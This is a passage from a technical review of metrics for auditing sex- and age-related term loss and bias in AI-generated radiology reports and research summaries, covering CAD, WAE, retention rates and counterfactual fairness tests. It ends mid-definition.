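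One method leaves the trained model unchanged and steers it while it writes. It takes pairs of reports that differ in their references to the past and records the model's internal vectors for each. The differences between the vectors give a direction that represents historical language, and shifting the model's state away from it makes such phrases less likely. This direction also contains clinical content, so a simple shift might turn "pneumonia" into "normal". To reduce this risk, the method sorts the findings into classes such as "worsened", "unchanged" and "device-related", calculates a direction for each, and combines the directions after removing the overlap between them.

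On MIMIC-CXR, this form of steering lowered a score for unsupported references to the past from 0.237 to 0.189. It also raised F1 averaged over the CheXpert labels from 0.224 to 0.321, so detection of labelled findings improved overall. Its effect on group-associated terms is conjecture, but worth checking. A method that makes historical language less likely might suppress "status post mastectomy", which refers to the past even when the X-ray shows the result. It might also suppress "AICD" through the device-related class.

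## Comparing each word's link to patient sex in reference and generated reports

Counting distinct words can show that a model's vocabulary has shrunk, but not whether radiologists use the lost words mainly for women or mainly for men. Parikh and colleagues developed Clinical Association Displacement (CAD) to find this out. For each word, CAD measures the link to one sex in the radiologists' reports and in the generated reports for the same patients, then tests whether the two differ. A second measure, Weighted Association Erasure (WAE), combines the changes into a single number. Both work well when a model uses a word differently from radiologists, but as printed, they fail in the case that matters most here, when the model stops using a word altogether.

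### From counts to a z-score

CAD starts with four numbers. Let $c_F$ and $c_M$ be how often a word occurs in the reports on women and on men, and let $N_F$ and $N_M$ be the total number of words in those reports. CAD adds 0.1 to each count, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and then takes the log ratio of the word's two shares:

$$\delta=\log\frac{(c_F+0.1)/N_F}{(c_M+0.1)/N_M}$$

The value is positive when a word is more common in women's reports and negative when it is more common in men's. A word twice as common in women's reports gets about 0.69, and one twice as common in men's gets about −0.69. Smoothing the total word counts as well would make almost no difference, since they are in the tens of thousands.

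The measure comes from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, looked for the words that best separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. They first tried subtracting a word's share of one party's speech from its share of the other's. For speeches on abortion, this put "to" near the top of the Democratic list and "the" near the top of the Republican one, because the shares of very common words vary most by chance. Ratios instead favor rare words, which can easily have extreme ratios by chance. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with only 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants, even though April has little to do with abortion.

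Their solution was to divide the log ratio by its standard error. In CAD's notation, the variance and the resulting z-score are approximately

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{c_F+0.1}+\frac{1}{c_M+0.1},\qquad z=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

Suppose women's and men's reports have the same total length, and radiologists use a word 40 times for women and twice for men. Then the log ratio $\delta$ is 2.95, its variance is 0.50 and $z$ is about 4.2. A word that occurs twice for women and never for men has a slightly higher $\delta$, 3.04, but its $z$ is only 0.9. At the usual 5% level, a link is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so only the first word's link to women is significant. The worked examples below use the same level.

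Monroe and colleagues use odds rather than shares, but they note that the two behave almost identically for any single word. They also warn against deleting common function words before counting, a shortcut that an auditor of medical text might be tempted to take. Standard lists of these words include "her", which carries much of the political content in speeches about abortion and may be the only word in a clinical summary that gives the patient's sex.

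*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) applies the measure to two groups of texts from experiments with AI agents. It ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two benchmarks, so a word ranks high only if it is distinctive on both. The same precaution would suit radiology, where one hospital's wording habits could look like a link to patient sex if that hospital sees more women.

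### Testing whether the link has changed

Monroe and colleagues also followed words over time, and plotted how "Iraq" moved between the parties after 2001. CAD goes further by testing the change itself. It subtracts the log ratio in the references from the log ratio in the generated reports and divides by the combined standard error:

$$D=\frac{\delta_{\mathrm{gen}}-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{gen}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{ref}}}}$$

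This is the displacement. If the model writes the example word five times for women and five times for men, $\delta_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is 0 and its variance is 0.39. The displacement is then −2.95/√0.89, or about −3.1. A shift that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 500 tests.

But an audit runs hundreds of such tests. With 500 words and no real change in any of them, a 5% level would flag about 25. CAD therefore applies a false-discovery correction, which aims to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged words. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the words by p-value and sets a cut-off that depends on rank. With 500 words, the cut-off is 0.0001 for the most significant word if it is the only one to pass, and 0.002 for the twentieth. The example word, with a p-value of 0.0018, would pass if about 20 of the 500 words had p-values at least that low,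 but could fail if it were the only word with a real change.

Words then fall into four categories, according to their displacement and their links before and after:

- Erasure: the references link the word to one sex, and the generated reports no longer do.
- New bias: the generated reports link the word to one sex, and the references don't. This is an emergent association.
- Bias flip: the link moves from one sex to the other.
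- Preservation: the link hasn't moved significantly.

"Preservation" means that the model agrees with radiologists, whether or not the link is justified. If radiologists describe women's symptoms less seriously than men's, a model that copies the habit preserves it. "New bias" is also only a statistical label, since a generated report might link a word to women because the model detected something that radiologists tend to leave out.

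### Results at six decoding settings

Parikh and colleagues applied CAD to the reports their fine-tuned Qwen model generated for 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The last column below shows the total of their counts.

| Setting | Erased | New bias | Flipped | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Beam search | 35 | 3 | 1 | 39 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 17 | 41 | 16 | 74 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4 | 45 | 33 | 82 |
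| Top-k | 5 | 25 | 44 | 74 |
| Nucleus | 3 | 65 | 69 | 137 |

The two settings with the best similarity scores, greedy decoding and beam search, erased the most links. Nucleus sampling, which had the lowest BERTScore, erased the fewest.

Switching from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling reduces erasures from 32 to 3 but increases new biases and flips from none to 134. Parikh and colleagues also varied the significance level of the displacement test, and sampled reports had more new associations across the whole range, so the pattern doesn't depend on one cut-off.

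The rise is harder to interpret than the fall because the settings produce different numbers of words that could become associated with one sex. With greedy decoding or beam search, the model used at most 38 different words in a handful of stock reports, while nucleus sampling used a far larger vocabulary. Dividing each count by the number of different words the setting produced would make the comparison fairer. Sampling several times from the same model would also help, because an association that appears in every run comes from the model, while one that appears in a single run probably comes from the random draw.

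A word can be counted as a flip when its link to patient sex has only been erased. Suppose the model writes the example word 10 times for women and 14 times for men. The displacement is −4.0, so the link to women has clearly weakened. The generated text now leans towards men, but its z-score is only −0.8, which is well within chance. An audit that counts every significant displacement with a change of direction as a flip would include this word, although "erased" describes it better. A word that has lost its link entirely will still lean slightly one way, and about half the time it will lean towards the opposite sex. The 69 flips under nucleus sampling would be alarming if each were a firm link to the other sex. If they were counted under this looser rule, many of them would be erasures, and the count of three erasures would be too low.

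### Mastectomy, AICD and pneumothorax

The clearest case of a lost link is "mastectomy", which the model probably never wrote. The corresponding case for men is "AICD", the implanted defibrillator, but here CAD could change for a harmless reason, because the device has several names. A model that writes "ICD", "defibrillator" or "left chest wall device" has kept some or all of the information, but CAD compares words, so it would still show a change for "AICD". An auditor would need to group the synonyms first. Grouping could also hide a loss of detail, since "device" also covers pacemakers, and a clinician planning an MRI scan needs to know which one the patient has.

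CAD doesn't account for negation, so it counts "pneumothorax" in "no pneumothorax" just as it does in "large pneumothorax". If a model began to write "no pneumothorax" more often for men, the word would become linked to men even if no man received the diagnosis. If the model instead missed real cases in women but kept ruling out the condition in everyone, the count might hardly change. For words like this, CAD can help an auditor decide where to look, but someone must then separate the statements that assert the finding from those that deny it. "Mastectomy" and "AICD" are less affected, because radiologists have little reason to write that a patient has had no mastectomy.

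### What happens to a word that vanishes

The example word can also show what happens to CAD when a word disappears completely from the generated reports. The following calculation is not in the paper, but applies its formulas to invented counts. The references again contain the word 40 times for women and twice for men, and the two groups have equal totals.

| Generated for women / men | $z$ in generated reports | Displacement $D$ | $D^2$ |
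|---|---|---|---|
| 36 / 4 | 4.2 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 / 14 | −0.8 | −4.0 | 16.1 |
| 5 / 5 | 0 | −3.1 | 9.7 |
| 0 / 0 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.4 |

If the model never writes the word, both smoothed counts are 0.1, so the log ratio is 0 and its variance is 1/0.1 + 1/0.1, or 20. The displacement is then −2.95/√20.5, or about −0.65, which is far from significant, so the printed rule classifies the word as stable. If the model instead writes the word ten times, split evenly between the sexes, the rule classifies the link as erased.

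This holds for any realistic word counts. With a variance of 20 or more, a vanished word could reach a displacement of −1.96 only if radiologists had used it about 4,600 times for women, or more than four times per woman's report, and never for men. The false-discovery correction would usually make the threshold stricter.

Monroe and colleagues state that their variance formula is an approximation for words whose counts are much larger than the smoothing constant. Here the constant is 0.1 and the count is zero, so the approximation fails. A more accurate calculation alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a word that never occurs gives no evidence about which sex it goes with, and so a change in the ratio can't be tested. The word's frequency has changed, from 42 to zero, but CAD doesn't test for changes in frequency.

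Raising the smoothing constant from 0.1 to 1 moves the displacement to −1.7, which is still not significant. Monroe and colleagues prefer a smoothing method that gives each word imaginary mentions in proportion to its usual frequency. If the example word gets 21 imaginary mentions for each sex, half of its total in the references, the displacement becomes −2.5, which is significant at the 5% level. But that result comes from the imaginary mentions, which amount to assuming that the model would have used the word equally for both sexes if it had used it at all. It is simpler to list separately every word that has a link in the references and is missing from the generated text, or to measure retention rates.

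A milder form of the same fault affects words that belong to one sex only. If "mastectomy" occurs 30 times for women and never for men, the men's smoothed count of 0.1 contributes a variance of 10, and $z$ is only 1.8. This is too low for CAD to detect a link, so it could not detect the link's loss either. If one man's report also contained the word, $z$ would rise to 3.4, although the word would be less exclusive to women. Yet 30 mentions for women and none for men are strong evidence of a link, since 30 tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only about once in 500 million attempts. With no mentions for men, the word needs about 50 for women before CAD detects the link. CAD did find a link for the real "mastectomy", so its counts must have been large enough or have included some men.

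### The printed rule and the reported counts

Parikh and colleagues seem not to have applied the printed rule exactly. Under that rule, greedy decoding and beam search should have shown very few erasures, because only words that the model still wrote could qualify, and these were mostly common words for normal findings. The reported counts are high instead. For beam search they add up to 39 changed words, but neither setting produced more than 38 different words. At least one of the 39 therefore never appeared in the generated text, unless the two counts define a word differently. The true number is probably much higher, because it is hard to believe that nearly every remaining word, including words like "no", had lost or gained a link to one sex.

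The most likely explanation is that the program that produced the counts handles missing words in a way the formula doesn't show. It might count a word as erased whenever the reference link is significant and the generated one isn't, without requiring a significant displacement. Or it could compare the z-scores directly. A drop from 4.2 to 0, divided by √2 because both scores have a standard error of 1, gives −2.9, which would be significant at the 5% level before correction. Either method would count many words as erased under greedy decoding.

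The paper alone doesn't show which rule the program followed. The code would, but the paper's reference list gives only a placeholder address for it, with the note "To be released upon acceptance". Anyone who builds an audit from the printed formulas should therefore first test it on a word deleted from every report. If the audit doesn't flag that word, it will miss the clearest cases of erasure.

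The main finding doesn't depend on how this is resolved. A model that uses at most 38 words across 2,000 patients has lost nearly all the group-associated terms that radiologists used, regardless of the results of a significance test. The exact number of erasures at each setting remains uncertain, and so does the size of the trade-off between erasures and new biases.

### Why the model that erases most gets the best WAE

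WAE averages the squared displacements over the vocabulary, giving more weight to more frequent words. With $\omega_w$ as the weight of word $w$, its general form is

$$\mathrm{WAE}=\frac{\sum_w \omega_w D_w^2}{\sum_w \omega_w}$$

A lower score is meant to be better, since zero would mean that no word's link to patient sex had changed. Parikh and colleagues computed the score with two weightings, and greedy decoding scored lowest of the six settings on both (2.49 and 0.19), even though it erased 32 links.

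The table of worked examples shows how this can happen. A vanished word adds only 0.4 to the sum before weighting. A word that the model uses 36 times for women and 4 times for men adds 0.8, although its link to women is as strong as in the references. A squared displacement due only to chance averages about 1, so a model that imitates radiologists perfectly, apart from chance variation, would tend to score around 1. A model that stops using a word scores below that. Since greedy decoding drops most of the vocabulary, its score includes hundreds of these very small terms.

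Changing the weights can't fix this. If the weights come from word frequency in the references, the missing word keeps its weight, but its squared term is small. If they come from word frequency in the generated reports, the word's weight is zero, so it adds nothing to the score. Weights that combine the two would fall in between.

Frequency weights also give WAE the same problem as ROUGE. Suppose the references contain 100,000 words, or 50 per report, and each word's weight is its frequency in that text. The example word then has a weight of 0.00042. Even if the model writes it five times for each sex, and CAD correctly finds a displacement of −3.1, the word adds only about 0.004 to WAE. The score mostly reflects common words, which appear thousands of times, so even a slight imbalance between the sexes is statistically detectable.

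Squaring also removes the direction of each shift, so WAE rises with an erased link, a new bias, a flip, or a link that becomes stronger than in the references. Nucleus sampling, with 134 new biases and flips, can therefore have a much worse WAE than greedy decoding even if it erased no more links. Despite its name, the score measures change in the associations of words that the model still uses, so a developer who tried to minimise it would have a reason to make the model write less. ROUGE creates the same incentive when a term is uncertain.

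A more useful summary would report the components separately, for example as the share of sex-linked reference words that are missing from the generated text, the share that appear there but are no longer linked to sex, and the number of new links per 100 words used. Greedy decoding would then do very badly on the first figure and well on the third, which would describe its reports accurately.

### Models trained mostly on one sex

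When Parikh and colleagues trained their model with two thirds of the examples from one sex, BERTScore hardly changed, but the gap in WAE between the sexes was +0.79 when the data skewed toward one sex and −0.94 when it skewed toward the other.

This is the best evidence for WAE, because a known cause produced opposite effects on a measure meant to detect it. However, the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. A lower WAE for one sex could mean that the model preserved that group's associations, or that it stopped using the relevant words. Listing the words behind each gap, or simply counting the words that vanished, would help tell which happened. Retraining each version from a different random start would show how much the gap varies by chance.

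A two-to-one skew is also mild compared with the imbalance for particular terms. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still contain very few examples of a word that occurs in 3% of women's reports, so a model trained on it may not have enough examples of "mastectomy" to learn the word. The 32 erasures came from a model trained on equal numbers of women and men.

### A second model

All the counts above come from one fine-tuned model, so the LLaVA-Rad replication matters. *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model* (2024) introduced LLaVA-Rad, a 7-billion-parameter chest X-ray model built on the weights of LLaVA-v1.5, a general model for images and text. The paper includes attention maps, which show the parts of an image the model attends to most as it writes a word. For some findings, these match the relevant part of the X-ray. A model that connects words to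 image regions in this way is more likely to write a rare word for the right patient.

As with the Qwen model, raising the temperature made LLaVA-Rad's reports much more varied but barely changed their similarity scores. But LLaVA-Rad collapsed much less under greedy decoding, so the Qwen model's 32 erasures shouldn't be treated as typical of report generators.

Variety in generated reports is also only indirect evidence about how words are linked to patient sex. In CT reports, Reg2RG wrote almost no duplicates but still missed most rare findings. A chest X-ray model could likewise phrase each report differently and never mention an operation.

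### Patients, groups and clinical meaning

The displacement test adds the variances of the reference and generated log ratios, as if the two sets of reports were independent samples. They are paired, because each generated report describes the same patient as a reference report. If the sample happens to include many women with mastectomies, both sets should contain "mastectomy" more often. When a model follows the references closely, the formula overestimates the uncertainty about the difference, so CAD will miss some real changes.

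Another dependence works in the opposite direction, because the variance formula treats each mention of a word as separate evidence when mentions actually come in clusters. A report on a patient with a defibrillator may name the device twice, and some patients have several X-rays. Template collapse makes the clustering extreme. If a model gives 300 patients the same report, the counts of all its words rise or fall together. A template that goes to slightly more men than women can then shift a dozen words at once, which CAD would count as several findings instead of one.

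Resampling patients would deal with both problems. The auditor draws 2,000 patients at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, keeps each patient's two reports together, and recalculates the change in the log ratio. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how uncertain the change is. For a word that the model never writes, the generated count is zero in every draw, so the artificial variance of 20 doesn't enter the calculation and a strong reference link would show up as lost. To check for false alarms, the auditor can shuffle the sex labels across patients, again keeping each patient's two reports together, and confirm that almost no erasures remain. Monroe and colleagues ran a similar check on Senate speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no party difference. Their strictest method found differences for only a handful of words, all very small.

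CAD also compares only two groups, female and male, and doesn't account for other differences between them. If the men in a sample are older or have more heart disease, "AICD" may be linked to age or illness as much as to sex. A model that lost the link might have lost heart disease terms for everyone. Monroe and colleagues show one way around this by comparing women and men within the same party. They note that regression can handle several characteristics at once, so a version of CAD could estimate the link to sex among patients of similar age. This would need a larger sample, because dividing a word's 30 mentions among age groups would leave few in each. Small counts would also make it harder to study older women or other combined groups, which Parikh and colleagues leave open.

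CAD also doesn't measure whether a word is in the right report, so a "mastectomy" that sampling assigns to the wrong woman still counts towards the link. Parikh and colleagues write that clinicians still need to confirm whether the erasures that CAD flags are clinically meaningful omissions. For the 32 words under greedy decoding, clinicians would have to check in each case whether the X-ray shows the finding and whether a reader of the report would have needed to know about it.

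## Counting which demographic terms survive

The published CAD formula can't detect a word that the model never writes, although Parikh and colleagues include such words in their definition of erasure. The retention rate, a direct count, can detect them. The auditor lists the demographic terms in each reference report, checks which ones appear in the report generated for the same patient, and divides the number found by the number listed. Unlike CAD, the retention rate doesn't count a "mastectomy" that appears in the wrong woman's report.

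### Three mentions out of thirty

Suppose 30 reference reports mention a mastectomy and 3 of the matching generated reports do. The retention rate is 10%, but with so few mentions, chance could have moved it a long way. The usual textbook interval runs from −0.7% to 20.7%, and a negative retention rate is impossible. The Wilson interval copes better with small counts. With $n$ mentions, an observed rate $\hat p$, and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

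$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 3 of 30 mentions survive, this gives an interval of 0.145 ± 0.111, or about 3.5% to 25.6%. The model clearly loses most mentions, but the true loss could be from 74% to 96%. If none of the 30 survived, the interval would be 0% to 11.4%, which would be firm evidence that the model drops nearly all mentions of the term.

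In the running example, those 30 mentions came from 2,000 reports. Narrowing the interval to between 7% and 14% would take 300 mentions, or 20,000 reports at the same rate. Searching the references for the word first takes less computation, because the auditor then generates reports only for patients whose references contain it. At the same rate, ReXGradient-160K, the collection used in the X-ray study, would contain about 2,400 mentions, though an auditor would have to leave out any reports used in training.

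An audit also needs patients whose reference reports lack the word. Suppose "mastectomy" appears in the reference reports of 30 out of 1,000 women. A model that put the word into a random 10% of the 1,000 generated reports would keep about 3 of the 30 true mentions and add about 97 false ones. Its retention rate would be about 10%, the same as that of a model that kept 3 true mentions and added no false ones.

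### Comparing groups

An auditor can't compare how often a model keeps "mastectomy" for women and for men, because men's references hardly ever contain the word. The auditor might instead compare "mastectomy" in women's reports with "AICD" in men's. If the model keeps 3 of 30 mentions of "mastectomy" and 9 of 30 mentions of "AICD", it keeps the men's term three times as often. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.10, and the true difference could be anything from about zero to 39 percentage points.

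To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 30%, the auditor needs about 60 mentions in each group. For 10% against 20%, the auditor needs about 200, or roughly 6,700 women's reports if 3% mention a mastectomy. More common terms require fewer reports. *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* (Hui, Policeni and colleagues, 2026) found that 8.1% of 7,237 CT studies of men aged 40 or older reported gynecomastia, an enlargement of male breast tissue. At that rate, about 2,500 men's reports would contain 200 mentions.

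Even a significant difference in how often "mastectomy" and "AICD" survive would not show that the model treats the sexes differently, because a metal defibrillator is easier to see on an X-ray than a missing breast outline. A better test is to compare the same word in both groups, for example by checking whether "AICD" survives as often in women's reports as in men's.

When two decoding rules are tested on the same 30 X-rays, only the patients whose results differ help to compare them. If greedy decoding keeps no mentions and sampling keeps six, all six differences favor sampling. Six differences would all favor the same rule by chance about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time.

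### Deciding what counts as the same term

As with CAD, the auditor has to group synonyms first, so that "absent left breast outline" counts as retaining "left mastectomy". Even broad search terms can miss mentions. Hui and colleagues searched their CT reports for breast findings using "breast", "gynecomastia" and phrases about breast imaging, but this search would miss a report that said only "status post mastectomy". They also found that radiologists described breast findings in many ways, with no standard vocabulary for CT.

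Counting concepts instead of words reduces this problem. *PadChest* (2019) contains more than 160,000 chest X-ray images with Spanish reports. It labels the reports with 299 medical entities and maps them to the Unified Medical Language System, which gives different wordings of one concept the same code. An auditor could count a term as retained whenever its code appears in both the reference report and the generated one. The list of synonyms should be final before anyone looks at the generated text, because adding wordings afterwards can inflate the retention rate.

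Like CAD, a retention count does not account for negation. If a reference says that a drug was safe in adults but not in children, and the summary says it was safe in adults and children, both age terms appear in the summary and retention is 100%. The auditor therefore has to record what the text says about each term. For an operation, that includes which side of the body was operated on.

A generated report may also keep a term but weaken the recommendation that goes with it. Patients had dedicated breast imaging in 18 of the 34 cases where the CT report directly recommended it, but in none of the 20 where the wording made it optional. Hui and colleagues cite another study that found no such difference, but a generator that softened the recommendation could affect care even if it kept the word "breast".

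Some terms appear several times in one text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that 32% of the facts they traced in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Counting each term once per report keeps a repeated term from dominating the rate, but it also counts "woman" as retained when the word survives in the opening line and has been dropped from the conclusion.

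### Terms that the reference lacks

Retention only measures terms that appear in the reference report. *PadChest* warns that radiologists don't systematically report medical devices or the marks of earlier surgery. What they report depends on the clinical context, the department that ordered the X-ray and their workload. The 30 women in the example are therefore the ones whose radiologists mentioned the operation. If a generated report correctly mentions a mastectomy for another woman, a comparison with the reference counts it as an error.

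The gaps are larger in clinical notes. Fox and colleagues at the AI evaluation company Composo compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the larger of the two collections. The researchers therefore built lists of facts from the transcripts. In a blind test on consultations with known facts, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

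They then removed single facts from notes and tested whether language models could detect the omissions. The best of eight judge designs, when assessing whole notes, scored the incomplete note below the complete one in 63% of pairs (counting ties as half; chance is 50%). The same design reached 94% for added or altered facts. Checking each listed fact separately worked better, and one such method flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. This supports auditing from a fixed list of terms, but a method that misses three quarters of incomplete notes can't replace human checks.

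Additions need a separate count, because retention only tracks terms that were in the reference and so can't reveal invented details. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial products that write notes from consultations. The products had no access to patient records, and invented details of patients' identities were among the most common failures.

### Age terms in research summaries

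Aghaebe and colleagues counted explicit demographic terms for age. They collected 44 systematic reviews, which pool evidence from many studies. Of these, 14 covered adults, 15 children and 15 older adults, and together they drew on about 1,200 primary studies. For each review, three models each summarized the abstracts of its primary studies. The researchers then compared the age terms in each summary with those in the published review's abstract.

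The models were GPT-4.1 Nano, Qwen2.5-14B and Longformer, an older model designed for long scientific documents. Search patterns and a language model extracted the age terms, and a manual check found 59 of 60 sampled annotations accurate. A term counted as retained if it matched exactly or if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a term in the other text. The similarity rule allows for synonyms, but it may also match terms that are only related, such as "young adults" and "older adults", a weakness it shares with BERTScore.

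Let $E_g$ be the set of age terms in the published abstract and $E_s$ the set in the generated summary. The retention score (ERS), the omission rate and the hallucination penalty (HP) are

$$\mathrm{ERS}=\frac{|E_s\cap E_g|}{|E_g|},\qquad \text{Omission}=1-\mathrm{ERS},\qquad \mathrm{HP}=\frac{|E_s\setminus \mathrm{Match}(E_g)|}{|E_s|}$$

HP is meant to be the share of the summary's age terms that match nothing in the reference. A further penalty, OP, applies when the summary's length $T_{\mathrm{gen}}$ exceeds a limit $T_{\max}$. The Demographic Salience Score (DSS) combines them:

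$$\mathrm{OP}=\frac{\max(0,\,T_{\mathrm{gen}}-T_{\max})}{T_{\max}},\qquad \mathrm{DSS}=\alpha\,\mathrm{ERS}-\gamma\,(\mathrm{HP}+\mathrm{OP})$$

Aghaebe and colleagues set both weights to 2, rescaled the result so that the best possible score is 1, and replaced negative scores with zero. With equal weights, the rescaled score is retention minus the two penalties.

The researchers ran each model with a regular prompt and with one that named the age group:

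| Model | Age group | BERTScore, regular | ERS, regular | ERS, age named | HP, regular | HP, age named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Adults | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Children | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| | Older adults | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Qwen | Adults | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| | Children | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2.06 |
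| | Older adults | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Longformer | Adults | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| | Children | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | Older adults | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With the regular prompt, Longformer kept 45% of the age terms in reviews of adults and 95% in reviews of older adults, but the BERTScores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.81. A developer who saw only the BERTScores would have no reason to suspect that the summaries for adults had lost more than half of their age terms.

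This difference doesn't prove that Longformer handles adults worse because of their age, since the two age groups come from different reviews. All three models kept fewer terms for adults than for older adults, and reviews of older adults may repeat the age group more often because age is their subject. The significance tests compared models within an age group. They support the finding that Longformer kept fewer adult terms than the other two models, but they don't test the difference between age groups (45% and 95%). The paper doesn't give the total number of age terms, which we would need to calculate a Wilson interval. The interval would also assume that terms are independent, and terms from the same review aren't.

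The score compares each summary with the published abstract, not with the text the model received, so some of the omissions and hallucinations it counts may not be model errors. One missing phrase was "mean age 73.66±14.67 years". If the reviewers calculated that figure themselves, it wouldn't appear in any of the abstracts the model read. Similarly, the researchers counted "prisoners" as a hallucination in a summary about helping young adults to stop smoking because the published abstract didn't mention them, but one of the primary studies might have.

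A hallucination penalty of 2.06 is impossible under the printed formula, which defines a proportion. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix probably explains it, since it divides the number of unsupported terms by the number of terms in the reference, not in the summary. Qwen would then have written roughly two unsupported age terms for every term in the published abstract. A few other numbers don't fit the formulas either. Longformer's omission rate for adults is printed as 0.50, but its retention implies 0.55, and its DSS for older adults is printed as 0.78 instead of 0.88. These discrepancies are much smaller than the gap in retention.

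The combined score can also hide what changed. When the prompt named older adults, Qwen's DSS fell from 0.79 to below zero solely because of the length penalty, while its retention and hallucination figures stayed the same. An auditor interested in lost terms should therefore report retention and unsupported terms separately.

### A high correlation with a nearly flat score

Aghaebe and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.923 between DSS and BERTScore. BERTScore can still miss the loss, because correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, regardless of how much either one changes. Longformer's DSS is 0.27 for adults, 0.63 for children and 0.78 for older adults, while its BERTScore is 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81. Those three pairs have a correlation of 0.96, although BERTScore changes by only 0.01.

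The paper doesn't state how many data points its correlation is based on. The nine combinations of model and age group under the regular prompt give only 0.44. They also give a weak positive correlation between DSS and FactCC, a measure of factual consistency, where the paper reports −0.99. Longformer's three age groups alone give −0.99 for FactCC and nearly the reported figure for BERTScore, so the published correlations may be based on only three points. If so, they are weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated values would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.923 about a quarter of the time.

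### Naming the group in the prompt

The study's second prompt stated which population the research covered and asked the model to keep this in mind, but it did not ask for age terms in the summary. GPT-4.1 Nano's retention for adults fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Qwen's rose from 0.78 to 0.93, but its summaries also contained more unsupported terms. Longformer's figures didn't change, perhaps because it wasn't designed to follow instructions. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since each group had at most 15 reviews and there was no significance test of the prompt's effect.

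General requests for accuracy can also backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether summaries by ten models broadened a study's conclusions, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Overall, asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the odds of a broad conclusion about 1.9 times as high as simply asking for a summary.

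The effect of the accuracy prompt varied between models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Switching from the plain prompt to the accuracy prompt raised the number of DeepSeek summaries with a broad conclusion from 46 to 87, but lowered the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31 to 24. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The predictable decoding that removed rare words from X-ray reports may therefore have helped preserve the limits of a study's findings. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count demographic terms, and the models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier.

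Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, found a similar dependence on the model in 4,500 summaries of partly synthetic menstrual-health records. Telling the models to stick to the evidence in the record consistently made the summaries agree with it more closely, but the effect on omissions differed among the three models. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore recount retained and unsupported terms for the model in use.

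### Rewriting that adds sex-specific content

A language model can also add demographic content. In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, Khan and Vaidean (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite seven public handouts on preventing heart disease, once for a 55-year-old man and once for a 55-year-old woman. The prompts asked for symptoms, risk factors and prevention advice specific to that sex.

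On a 10-point checklist of sex-specific medical content, the originals had a median of 3, the male versions 7 and the female versions 10. The original handouts from the American CDC and the British NHS scored 0. Their retention rate would be undefined because they had no sex-specific content to retain.

The gain for women was statistically significant, but the gain for men was not when the researchers compared the male versions directly with the originals. Four of the seven male versions left out erectile dysfunction, which can be a warning sign of heart disease. The checklist was new and had no outside validation, and two raters agreed poorly on the male versions. The study covered only seven handouts and one model. It shows that GPT-4 can add such content when a prompt asks for it, but gives little evidence of what a model does without that request.

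Some of the additions were stereotypes. One male version said that men are more likely to "bottle up emotions", and three female versions described women as more prone to stress or more affected by it, without citing evidence. A count of explicit terms would include "men" and "women" in these sentences whether or not the claims were true.

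## Changing only the patient's sex and comparing the summaries

A counterfactual test needs no reference text, whereas a retention rate depends on one and on a list of terms to look for. The auditor writes two versions of a record that differ only in the patient's sex, has a model summarise both, and compares the summaries. Because the rest of the record is the same, any systematic difference must come from the model. The test is well suited to checking words that describe how serious a patient's needs are, such as "complex".

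### Systematic and random differences

The main example is the study of care records by Rickman, who uses a definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues published in 2017. Let $A$ be the patient's sex, $X$ the rest of the record and $\hat Y$ the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output $y$,

$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid A=a,X=x)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid A=a,X=x)$$

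The left side is the probability of the output with the patient's actual sex, $a$, and the right side is its probability with the sex switched to $a'$.

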